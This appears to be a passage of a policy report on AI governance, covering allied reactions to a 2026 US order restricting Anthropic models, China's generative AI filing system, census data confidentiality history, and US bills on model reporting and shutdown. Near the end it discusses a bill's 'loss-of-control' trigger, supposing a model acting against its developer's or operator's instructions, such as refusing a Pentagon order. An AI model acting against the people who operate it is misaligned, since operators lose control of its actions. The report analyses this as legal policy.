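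Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance of the internet. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry (2026) recalls that President Obama tried to calm Americans by saying that the PRISM program did not apply to US citizens, which everyone else took to mean that it applied to them. Kerry thinks the June order, which also singled out foreigners, "brands allies as adversaries" and will lead them to treat the United States as an adversary too.

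The Obama administration tried to repair the damage by declassifying many documents, appointing outside experts to review surveillance and, in 2014, adding safeguards for foreigners. Even so, the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. This is good evidence that distrust can outlast the policy that caused it and have legal effects years later.

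European politicians called for a European internet after 2013, but the EU still gets 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to EU figures that Nolan cites. If the response to the June order follows the same course, European courts and regulators may become more demanding while most customers stay with American products.

### How mixed motives weaken a safety warning

A government that restricts a model for safety reasons is also telling other governments that the model is dangerous. How much they learn from this depends on what else that government uses such restrictions for.

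Suppose American companies release 100 powerful models over several years, and 10 of them are dangerous. Careful officials restrict 9 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 3 harmless ones. A foreign government that learns a model has been restricted can then estimate a 75 percent chance (9 in 12) that it is dangerous. Now suppose the officials also restrict 24 harmless models to win trade concessions or punish companies, citing safety each time. The chance falls to 25 percent (9 in 36). The officials still catch the same 9 dangerous models, but a foreign health minister has much less reason to remove the next restricted model from hospitals.

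Suspicion could also harm joint testing. To find out whether a model can attack a power grid, a Dutch agency might need to give American testers details of the software that runs the Dutch grid. The agency would hesitate if it thought the National Security Agency would keep any flaws found in that software for its own use. Inspections of data centers would raise the same problem.

The French Council's note shows that some official advisers discount safety claims. The Council interprets the order as an extension of the chip controls against China, meant partly to stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on Fable's answers. It also describes warnings of catastrophic risk as a strategy that large technology companies use to keep advanced AI in a few hands. The Council says this strategy predates the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, so the order probably confirmed a suspicion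 it already held.

Most governments reacted differently. The Commission, Macron and von der Leyen all accepted that the models could be dangerous, even though Shamir found Washington's motives hard to interpret after its quarrel with Anthropic. They could check Washington's claims against an evaluation of an early version of Mythos, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had published in April. That version was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

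Independent tests like this one can make up for mixed motives, because a foreign government that can examine a model has less need to trust Washington. The June order made such tests harder. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the restrictions on foreigners also covered foreign safety institutes, and argues that this weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis.

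### Shared testing after the order

Foreign governments have mostly asked for more joint testing, which suggests that the order did not destroy their trust in American safety measures. Japan plans evaluations with foreign agencies, and the Dutch government has been studying whether to found an independent safety institute modeled on Britain's. The Dutch government had begun the study before it answered parliament's questions about the order, and it expected a recommendation in September.

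Cybersecurity specialists also kept working together. The German Marshall Fund reports that more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter within a week asking Washington to lift the restrictions. It describes trust between American and European specialists as robust, thanks to years of joint operations and shared intelligence. The institute doesn't measure that trust, but the letter shows that American and foreign experts jointly opposed the order.

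Many specialists thought the order had hurt defenders. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it kept the models from allies just when those allies were supposed to be using them for defense. The Dutch government was less worried, citing independent research indicating that other models can also find many software flaws. It also advised caution about relying on any non-European company's model for this work.

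The clearest setback to shared testing came when the American company Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic had not given the model to AISI beforehand, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web. The newspaper said that this had never happened before with a major model, and that comparable American organizations had received access. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to align with the Trump administration. Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly, and there is no public evidence that the U.S. government asked for it.

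Other tests went ahead, so the missed test may have been a single decision rather than a new policy. AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September, although it did not get version 5.1.

Kerry wants the United States to review leading models with its allies through the international network of AI safety institutes. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization in London, does not expect such cooperation. According to The Next Web, he argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Suspicion about motives can therefore be mutual, with Americans doubting whether a foreign safety test is only about safety.

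Foreign governments benefit from testing American models because they learn about products they depend on. They would give up more by letting American officials inspect their own data centers or chips. CoCom's members refused that kind of inspection after the pipeline dispute of 1982. No government is known to have refused an inspection because of the June order, but Washington has not yet required the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

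### Would a sincere order have caused the same reaction?

Other governments might have reacted in much the same way to a sincere safety order. If American officials had restricted Fable purely because it was dangerous, a company in Toronto or Munich would still have lost it overnight with no way to appeal. Carney's remark that nobody had done anything wrong makes sense only if the problem was dependence. Wachter told Nolan that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology "but never really felt" it. Dutch ministers responded to the order without discussing its motive.

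The timing of the spending plans supports this explanation. Canada and the EU announced theirs before the order. Kerry counts 46 countries already putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. These governments wanted alternatives whether or not US officials were honest about safety.

Countries usually accept dependence on foreign suppliers when they expect the supply to continue. European countries, for example, import many essential goods from one another without demanding national substitutes. Kerry calls distrust of American technology, companies and government "a leading factor" in the demand for national AI. Nolan cites sudden tariffs and Trump's demand for Greenland as reasons dependence on the United States had come to feel dangerous. On this view, earlier disputes had taught foreign governments to doubt Washington, and the order mattered because it showed how quickly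 Washington could act.

Besides dependence and motive, the complaints in June concerned unequal treatment. The Commission called the measure discriminatory, and Macron called it nationalist, because it applied to foreigners and exempted Americans. Officials could have avoided that complaint by restricting dangerous uses for everyone, warning allied governments in advance and letting their safety institutes keep testing the models, though Carney would still have wanted a second supplier.

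## China's registration of generative AI services

The texts that set out China's main control over AI models openly include political control among their aims. Their purpose is therefore clearer than that of the June order, which left foreign governments to guess how much of it was about safety. A company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public generally has to convince the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that summoned Nvidia in 2025, that the model gives acceptable answers. The same procedure also covers personal data and technical security.

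### From a notice to a permit

The system began with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news feed or video app. The rules, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, took effect in March 2022. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or can mobilize people must file within 10 working days of launching it. The provider reports its name, the algorithm's type and use, and its own assessment of the algorithm. If the materials are complete, officials must grant the filing within 30 working days and publish a number for it. On paper, then, officials check the documents of a service that is already running.

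The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which AGORA reproduces in English, took effect in August 2023. Like the 2022 rules, Article 17 requires a security assessment, and it applies the same filing procedure to generative AI. It does not mention approval before launch.

Officials soon demanded approval anyway. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and learned that there were now two procedures. The algorithm filing was still largely a formality, but officials also tested generative AI models before they were released to the public. Lawyers at the firm Fangda Partners still describe a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

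Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built a chatbot. It files its algorithm, then applies to the provincial office of the CAC with a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. It also opens accounts through which officials, or an outside agency working for them, can question the chatbot. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. According to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, a company cannot really fail, but it may repeat these steps for a long time. Article 17 sets no deadline for the assessment. Once the national CAC has completed the filing, the chatbot can go online. A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model registers it with the local office.

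Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, who studies Chinese regulation, cites lawyers who say that many companies now only need to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, writes that officials turned registration into something like a license by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots, though the lawyers also said that practice kept changing and differed between companies.

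The register has grown quickly. The CAC accepted 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024 (Singer and Sheehan, *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025), and added 446 in 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By October 31, 2026, the total was 1,245 services, plus 955 apps and functions built on filed models, according to the CAC's latest notice (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects companies.

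### What the tests cover

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out what a company should test. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard lists 31 risks in training data and in a model's answers. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

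| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870 questions.

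The first group makes up about a quarter of the list, but not all of it is political. Three of its eight risks are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's security, interests or image, and encouraging separatism or undermining national unity. Another three, which cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography, would worry regulators in many democracies. The last two are "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, and officials can interpret both as politically as they like. Political content therefore accounts for three to five of the 31 risks. It also gets more attention than most other risks. Each risk in the first group needs at least 50 test questions and 200 blocked keywords, whereas leaking a trade secret needs 20 questions and no keywords.

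None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping human control. An assessor could count instructions for a cyberattack as content that the law prohibits, but would be judging the text of the answer rather than whether the attack would work.

To pass, at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or plainly invite illegal content, and answer all others. The company must have at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot therefore has to discuss politics acceptably to pass, rather than stay silent about it.

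The rules on personal data resemble those in Europe. A developer needs people's consent before it trains a model on their personal information, and it must give users a convenient way to keep their chats out of training, for example one that takes no more than four clicks. The technical rules require developers to check regularly for backdoors and to keep the systems that train the model separate from those that serve users.

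But the provider must also monitor its users. It must scan what they type and warn them that it will suspend those who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy information". Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires it to report illegal activity to the authorities. Even a model that runs on a phone must keep safety logs that it can upload or export. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard in such a competitive industry.

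### A purpose written in from the start

Content control was part of these rules from the start, so it is not mission creep here. The first article of the 2022 rules lists the "Socialist core value view" before national security and citizens' rights, and the list of duties in the Interim Measures also begins with it. Zou and Zhang also conclude that the measures focus particularly on the content of information.

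A purpose written into a rule from the start can be more oppressive than one added later, but it calls for a different objection. Critics of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic could argue that a rule about foreign military intelligence did not cover a programmer in Toronto. If Chinese officials send back a model for its answers about Taiwan, the text of the law supports them, so a developer can criticize only the law itself.

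The officials' power did change, however, when they turned a requirement to notify them after launch into a requirement to get their permission before it. They did this almost imperceptibly, in Koops's sense. The only official hint that Bit Wise found was that the CAC publishes generative AI filings in a separate list. "Practice started first," one lawyer said, "and then formal law-making may follow later." The officials stretched their legal authority, but for the same purpose as before.

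Loesel uses this history to warn Washington that a light registration requirement can become a government veto over products. The warning is sound about procedure, and the American review framework of June 2026 has also proved less voluntary than it looked. But China is a poor example of a safety review that turned into censorship, because the ideological condition was there from the start.

### Help for Chinese companies

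The CAC's first draft of the Interim Measures, in April 2023, would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and of everything their models produced. No developer could have met this requirement. Chinese scholars published softer wording, and Baidu, which had just released a limited version of its chatbot, quietly lobbied for changes. The final version only requires "effective measures" to improve the data, and it exempts models that a developer does not offer to the public.

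Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to ChatGPT, which showed Chinese leaders that China had fallen behind, and to a weak economy, which grew only 3.1 percent in 2022. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final text directly after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan also suggest that officials came to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a forbidden statement about Tiananmen reaches one person in a chat but can reach millions in a post.

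The easing favored industry, but officials made the changes openly. They published the draft, critics responded to it, and the final text lists the "healthy development" of generative AI as one of its aims.

Officials have since begun to use the register as a measure of industrial success. In December 2025 the CAC cited its 700 filings in an account of China's technological breakthroughs, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). Beijing's city government announced in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city had 30 percent of the country's registered models. This is a mild form of mission creep, since neither founding text mentions such a use. It could still matter, because local officials who compete for the most filings have less reason to be strict. The CAC still enforces its rules, though. The law firm Merits & Tree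 reports in *人工智能月刊* (2026) that the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products.

Using registration to favor Chinese chips would be a bigger shift. The Interim Measures encourage the use of "safe and reliable" chips, and a technical document of February 2024, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), added a security assessment of the hardware and software supply chain. A reviewer could use such an assessment to push developers away from Nvidia. But the requirements in the 2025 standard cover audits of software frameworks and code and do not mention chips. When Beijing did discourage companies from buying Nvidia's chips, it used customs checks and direct instructions. The CAC does not publish unsuccessful applications, so a reviewer's objection to American hardware would not appear in any public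 record.

### Frontier risks and the planned AI law

Until a few years ago, "AI safety" in China largely meant content control. Singer and Sheehan say that senior academics close to the government then began warning of catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. Around the beginning of 2025, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul in 2024. President Xi Jinping has also warned of unprecedented risks. The list in the national standard, which the government issued in April 2025, does not yet reflect this concern.

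China has no comprehensive AI law, as Caixin notes in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), but on November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, promised to speed up work on one. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government wants safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and wants developers to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. The government also plans to lower compliance costs and create "sandboxes" where companies can test products with more room for error. Wang therefore presented safety and help for industry as one program.

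The words "whole life cycle" matter because the Interim Measures apply only once a company offers a service to the public. Before then, someone could steal a model, or the model could cause damage while its developer was using it internally. If the new law covers that period, lawmakers will have openly given the system a further purpose. The incident reports could also serve other aims, because early notice of software flaws would give Beijing the same conflict of interest that the NSA has.

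Some scholars think China's regulators have already learned useful skills. Singer and Sheehan write that the 2022 rules gave officials "hands-on experience" with AI companies, which taught them what information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible. Sheehan had earlier written in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that regulators elsewhere could learn from the rules. Bit Wise adds that a power to hold back models could become a formidable tool against frontier risks.

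They are right about the procedure. The CAC can question a model before release and delay it, and has done so for more than three years. But its tests are the wrong kind for finding dangerous capabilities. A trained reader with a list can tell whether an answer insults a martyr, but finding out whether a model can break into a network takes security specialists and a simulated network, such as the one Britain's AI Security Institute used on Mythos. The pass mark would also have to be stricter, because a chatbot that gives an unacceptable answer one time in ten is a nuisance, while giving working instructions for a biological weapon that often would be catastrophic.

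### What a Chinese safety claim tells foreigners

Foreign companies mostly treat the system as a condition of entry. Article 20 lets the CAC arrange to block foreign services that break the rules, so a company that wants Chinese customers has to comply. In November 2026 Apple's AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline Yicai ran alongside *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The filing is evidence that Apple is interested in the market, but it doesn't show whether Apple has confidence in the tests.

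There is little evidence of how foreign governments judge Chinese safety claims. One obstacle is that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, as CSET's translators explain, and the standard's drafters chose "security" for its English title. A foreign official who hears that a model is *anquan* still has to ask which danger the speaker means. American and Chinese officials have also had different priorities. When they met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss AI safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted mainly of foreign affairs specialists. The talks stalled, according to Singer and Sheehan.

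China has since tried to present itself as a partner in AI safety. In early 2025 it launched an association that describes itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes, and Singer and Sheehan find the association's claim to have government support credible. In November 2026 Wang called on countries to develop safety standards together and warn one another about vulnerabilities (Sina Finance, *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对*, 2026). He added that a Chinese model had recently helped in the response to an international security incident.

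A CAC filing number does little to support such an appeal. The public list of 31 risks shows that a model could pass without anyone checking whether it can carry out a cyberattack. The filing is better in one respect than an American order with mixed motives, because foreigners know what the approval means. But if Beijing announces that a model is too dangerous to release, other governments will want to know whether the danger is political. They could judge that more easily if China tested for dangerous capabilities separately and let foreign institutes repeat the tests.

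## Legal limits on reuse and how well they have held

China's rules state their purposes openly, but a stated purpose restrains officials only if the law also forbids other uses. American census law has included such a ban for more than a century, and officials have repeatedly found ways around it.

### The census ban and the Second War Powers Act of 1942

The ban began as a promise to businesses. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace it to nineteenth-century statisticians who wanted companies to answer fully, without fear that regulators, tax collectors or competitors would see their answers. In the early 1900s the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the Census Bureau to share its factory files with the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated big companies for the same department. The census director refused because his bureau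 had pledged secrecy, and the cabinet backed him. In 1909 Congress wrote the rule into law, so that officials could use a company's answers "only for the statistical purposes for which it is supplied".

At first, only a promise protected ordinary people's census answers. Before the 1910 census, President Taft proclaimed that it had nothing to do with taxes, the army or law enforcement, and that answering could not harm anyone. During the First World War, officials used individual answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft, arguing that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law.

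Congress later gave people's answers legal protection too, but it lifted that protection in March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act let the commerce secretary give other agencies individual census records for use in "the conduct of the war". According to research by Seltzer and Anderson reported in the Los Angeles Times (2007), the Census Bureau helped lobby for the change. In August 1943, while investigating reported threats to President Roosevelt, the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington. The bureau released information about 79 people, according to HeraldNet.

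The bureau answered in only seven days. In Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, Seltzer calls this a sign of "a well-established path". That may be right, but a threat to the president's life would also explain the speed, and the records did not show that the bureau had released names from other parts of the country. The bureau had also supplied counts of Japanese Americans by neighborhood, which contained no names but let the army see where to look.

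Fordham University reports that the researchers concluded the bureau broke no law. Congress had openly allowed the new use, so this was not mission creep either. But a vote to allow a new use gives fair warning only to people who have not yet reported. The people on the list had answered the 1940 census before Congress changed the rule, and they could not take their answers back.

The wartime power ended in 1947, and later laws closed some of the gaps. In an antitrust case against the St. Regis Paper Company, the government demanded the company's own file copies of its census forms. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the law did not protect those copies, and Congress changed the law the next year to protect them. A 2002 statute extended similar limits to surveys by other statistical agencies. Officials who break them face up to five years in prison.

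Group figures remained a weak point in census confidentiality. In 2004 it emerged that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security data on people of Arab ancestry by zip code. The problem would be worse in AI reporting because so few companies are involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its reporting thresholds in 2024, so a state total that names no company might still describe a single developer.

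### What AI laws forbid officials to do with reports

AI laws mostly regulate who may read a report, and have less to say about what the reader may use it for.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to the census rule. Article 78 requires regulators to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only data that they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their powers under the act, and they must delete it once it has served the purpose they obtained it for. But the article does not flatly forbid them to use the data for other purposes before then. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, does, with a few exceptions.

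California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these documents from public records requests and limits access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need to know. But the office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies" after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The office does not have to restrict what the recipients do with them.

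New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The difference that matters most for reuse is that New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers.

Congress may replace both state systems. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would set up federal reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office lists the California and New York laws among those whose reporting rules the bill aims to override. The bill would let only officials with a "specific need to know" read incident and risk reports, but it does not specify what they must need the reports for.

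Suppose a developer reports that intruders have copied a model's weights from a data center in Oregon. An official who handles chip licenses could claim a need to know because the data center's owner has applied to export chips. A clause like the one in the 1909 census law would stop that reuse, since the developer did not supply the report for licensing decisions.

But a clause that strict could also stop the safety office from telling the FBI about the theft. Anderson and Seltzer found that companies generally accepted the sharing of their information for war planning and procurement in the 1940s, but that requests from the Justice Department and regulators caused lasting conflict. A better clause would name the agencies that may receive a report and the dangers that justify sending it, and would bar agencies from using it in trade, tax and procurement decisions.

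Deletion is the only limit in these laws that a later legislature cannot undo, because Congress cannot open a file that no longer exists. When a committee chairman threatened to subpoena the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records on individual carmakers, Ethelbert Stewart, who led the bureau in the 1920s, reportedly answered, "You do, and I'll burn them first." The drawback of deletion is that investigators may need old reports to understand a later accident.

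### Who should hold the data

The early census director could refuse an order because his bureau had its own job and had promised to protect its data. But in 1942 the same bureau wanted the restriction on reuse lifted. A separate agency therefore protects data only while its leaders value that promise more than the new use.

Most AI laws separate the two jobs even less. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, is part of the European Commission department that also promotes Europe's AI industry. The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. BIS, which decides on chip licenses, is in the same department.

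The bill does offer one real separation between developers' records and the government. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private inspector. The inspector would see the company's unredacted records and send the government an assessment at least every six months, so most of the raw material would never enter a government file. The weak point is the inspector's license, which the under secretary must revoke on several grounds, including that new technology has made the inspector's methods obsolete. An official who wanted extra information could hint at revocation. The inspectors would also depend on developers for business, whereas UNMOVIC's staff in Iraq depended on no government for their salaries.

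### Two bills on shutting down a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model. A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give a similar power to the secretary of homeland security. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, the same day as Obernolte's bill. The two bills differ most in how they would limit the official who gives the order.

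| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None |
| Renewal | Only on a new written finding | Not needed |
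| Publication | Final orders, renewals and withdrawals | Not required |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | A report, with no deadline |
| Court review | Final orders only, except for constitutional claims | Any order, if the company asks within 60 days |
| Closes other legal routes | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | No |

The June order against Anthropic is a useful test. Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been law on June 12, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had issued a provisional order under it:

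1. He would have had to warn Anthropic and give it a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent for that.
2. Congress would have received the order and its preliminary basis by June 15.
3. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on June 13, Lutnick would have had until July 13 to decide. He would have had to show his evidence and prove that it justified the order.
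4. The order would have lapsed by July 20 unless he had made it final.

Lutnick would probably have struggled at step 3, where a risk of helping with a cyber weapon counts only if the help "is not publicly available". Anthropic found that models already on the market could write the same exploit demonstration.

The act would also have made it much harder to bargain over the model's return. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once they are met or the danger has passed. When Lutnick withdrew the actual controls, he recorded Anthropic's promises about future models. Under the bill, he could not have kept the controls in place to get such promises if Fable itself was safe.

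But the real controls lasted 18 days, and under the bill, more than twice that time could have passed before any court could consider an ordinary claim that the secretary had exceeded his powers. The public might not have seen the order either, because the bill requires publication of final orders but not provisional ones. In the real case, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, objected that the department and Anthropic had negotiated "outside of public view".

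To stop officials from reusing authority, the bill makes its own procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used any other law to restrict a model on that ground, the developer could sue. The clause would not cover an official who cited a different reason, such as foreign espionage, or a danger too small to count as catastrophic. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, so Anthropic would first have had to prove his reason. Officials have avoided a similar ban before. Export law forbids license fees, so the government collected its share of chip sales through a tariff instead.

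The AI Kill Switch Act offers quicker access to a court, but its triggers are looser. They include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its "developer or operator" did not intend. One listed example is a model that acts against either party's instructions in a high-stakes setting. If the Pentagon operates Claude and Claude refuses an order because Anthropic trained it to, an official could argue that the refusal qualifies. A court might reject that argument because the developer intended the refusal, but Congress could remove the ambiguity by changing a few words.

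An order under this bill could also require a company to suspend specific accounts, including any the secretary identified as likely to violate the law or the company's terms of service. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but it would still extend a power aimed at runaway software to individual users. The bill's confidentiality clause only blocks public records requests.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Both bills will die if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

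### A license that officials must grant

Neither bill would make every developer get approval before releasing a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the legal risks if Congress required such approval. Under what they call approval regulation, a company would have to show through testing and analysis that a model was safe before the government let the company train or release it.

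They expect courts to treat this as an administrative prior restraint, a form of licensing that can be lawful even when it affects speech. The Supreme Court described the safeguards such licensing needs in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The censor must act within a short, fixed time and bear the burden of proof, and a court must be able to rule promptly. The FRONTIER Act's shutdown power sets a short deadline and puts the burden of proof on the government, but it postpones court review.

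Mark and Scher also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when, which could limit the reuse of permission for other aims. Suppose a statute promised a license within 60 days to any model that passed five published tests. If an official then asked for a new factory in Ohio, a developer whose model had passed could demand its license in court. The Gulf governments that negotiated for chips in 2025 had no such right.

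This limit gives the agency less flexibility. A model could pass all five tests and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test, and the agency would have to approve it or find another legal reason to refuse. Mark and Scher themselves worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. An agency might impose an emergency delay when a new danger appears, but officials could misuse that too unless it expired quickly.

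### Courts and short orders

Courts are slow in some cases but not in others. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, but the IEEPA tariffs stood for about a year.

A very short order can end before a court has time to rule, as happened in Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order. The threat of another order remained, because the Commerce Department "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Federal courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it was too brief to litigate and is likely to recur between the same parties. Anthropic could have made that argument more easily than a customer, but it had good commercial reasons not to sue the department that had just lifted restrictions on its models.

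Judicial review therefore works best against long-lasting measures and for companies that can afford to sue. Its effectiveness also depends on what the statute says. The Supreme Court's 1961 St. Regis ruling weakened census confidentiality, and Congress had to pass a law to restore it.

### The AI Overwatch Act's 30-day review

Legislators could also review decisions before they take effect. According to Mayer Brown, the version of the AI Overwatch Act that Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025 would require the government to notify Congress 30 days before licensing advanced AI chips for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela or Macau. Mast took the idea from arms sales, arguing that if Congress oversees missile sales to other countries, "the same should be said for chips".

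For example, Congress would have had a month to object to the 150,000 chips for Tencent before BIS licensed them. An official who had approved a doubtful sale in exchange for money would have had to defend it while Congress could still act.

Judging by past arms sales, Congress would rarely block a license. Since the Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in 1983, Congress has had to pass a resolution that the president can veto in order to block a sale. In 2019 both chambers voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. The delay is still useful, because administrations sometimes change a sale to avoid a public fight.

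Legislators can also use approvals as leverage. In 2023 a bipartisan group of senators said Congress should not approve the sale of F-16 fighter jets to Turkey until Turkey let Sweden and Finland join NATO. A senator could treat a chip license the same way.

The act's largest gap is that its list of countries leaves out the Gulf states, so it would not have applied to the deal in which they promised investment in return for chips.

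The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version of the act. The act is also one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in the annual defense bill. According to Senator Banks's office, the Senate's version shortened a ban on sales of the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwells, from two years to 18 months. Faisal describes that ban as the act's main feature. Without the final text, it was unclear on December 4 whether the 30-day review was still in the act.

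### Would a dedicated statute reduce abuse?

Supporters of new legislation argue that officials stretch old laws when no suitable law exists. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, the bill's sponsors complain that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Earlier cases support this argument. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require safety reports because Congress had passed no law requiring them, and presidents ran export controls under emergency powers for years because the export statute had expired.

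But a purpose-built law can also authorize the harm. The Census Bureau followed the Second War Powers Act when it gave the Secret Service its list, and Congress had meant IEEPA to restrain presidents. The FRONTIER Act would let a secretary halt a company's "development" and "internal use" of a model, which export law does not clearly cover when an American company works with American staff. A hostile secretary could stop a developer from training its next model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, which could do lasting damage in a fast-moving industry.

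Officials already have much of the power at issue, so this fear is not decisive. The June order showed this when Lutnick took two models off the market with a letter. Without a new statute, officials would keep that power and face none of the deadlines, written findings or duties to Congress that the FRONTIER Act would impose. That favors legislation, but only if it stops officials from using older laws instead. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, lost in court on one and won on the other. The AI Kill Switch Act would add another power without removing any, so officials could pick whichever law had the fewest conditions.

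Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine and require a new statute. That is less certain since the tariff ruling, in which only three justices relied on it.

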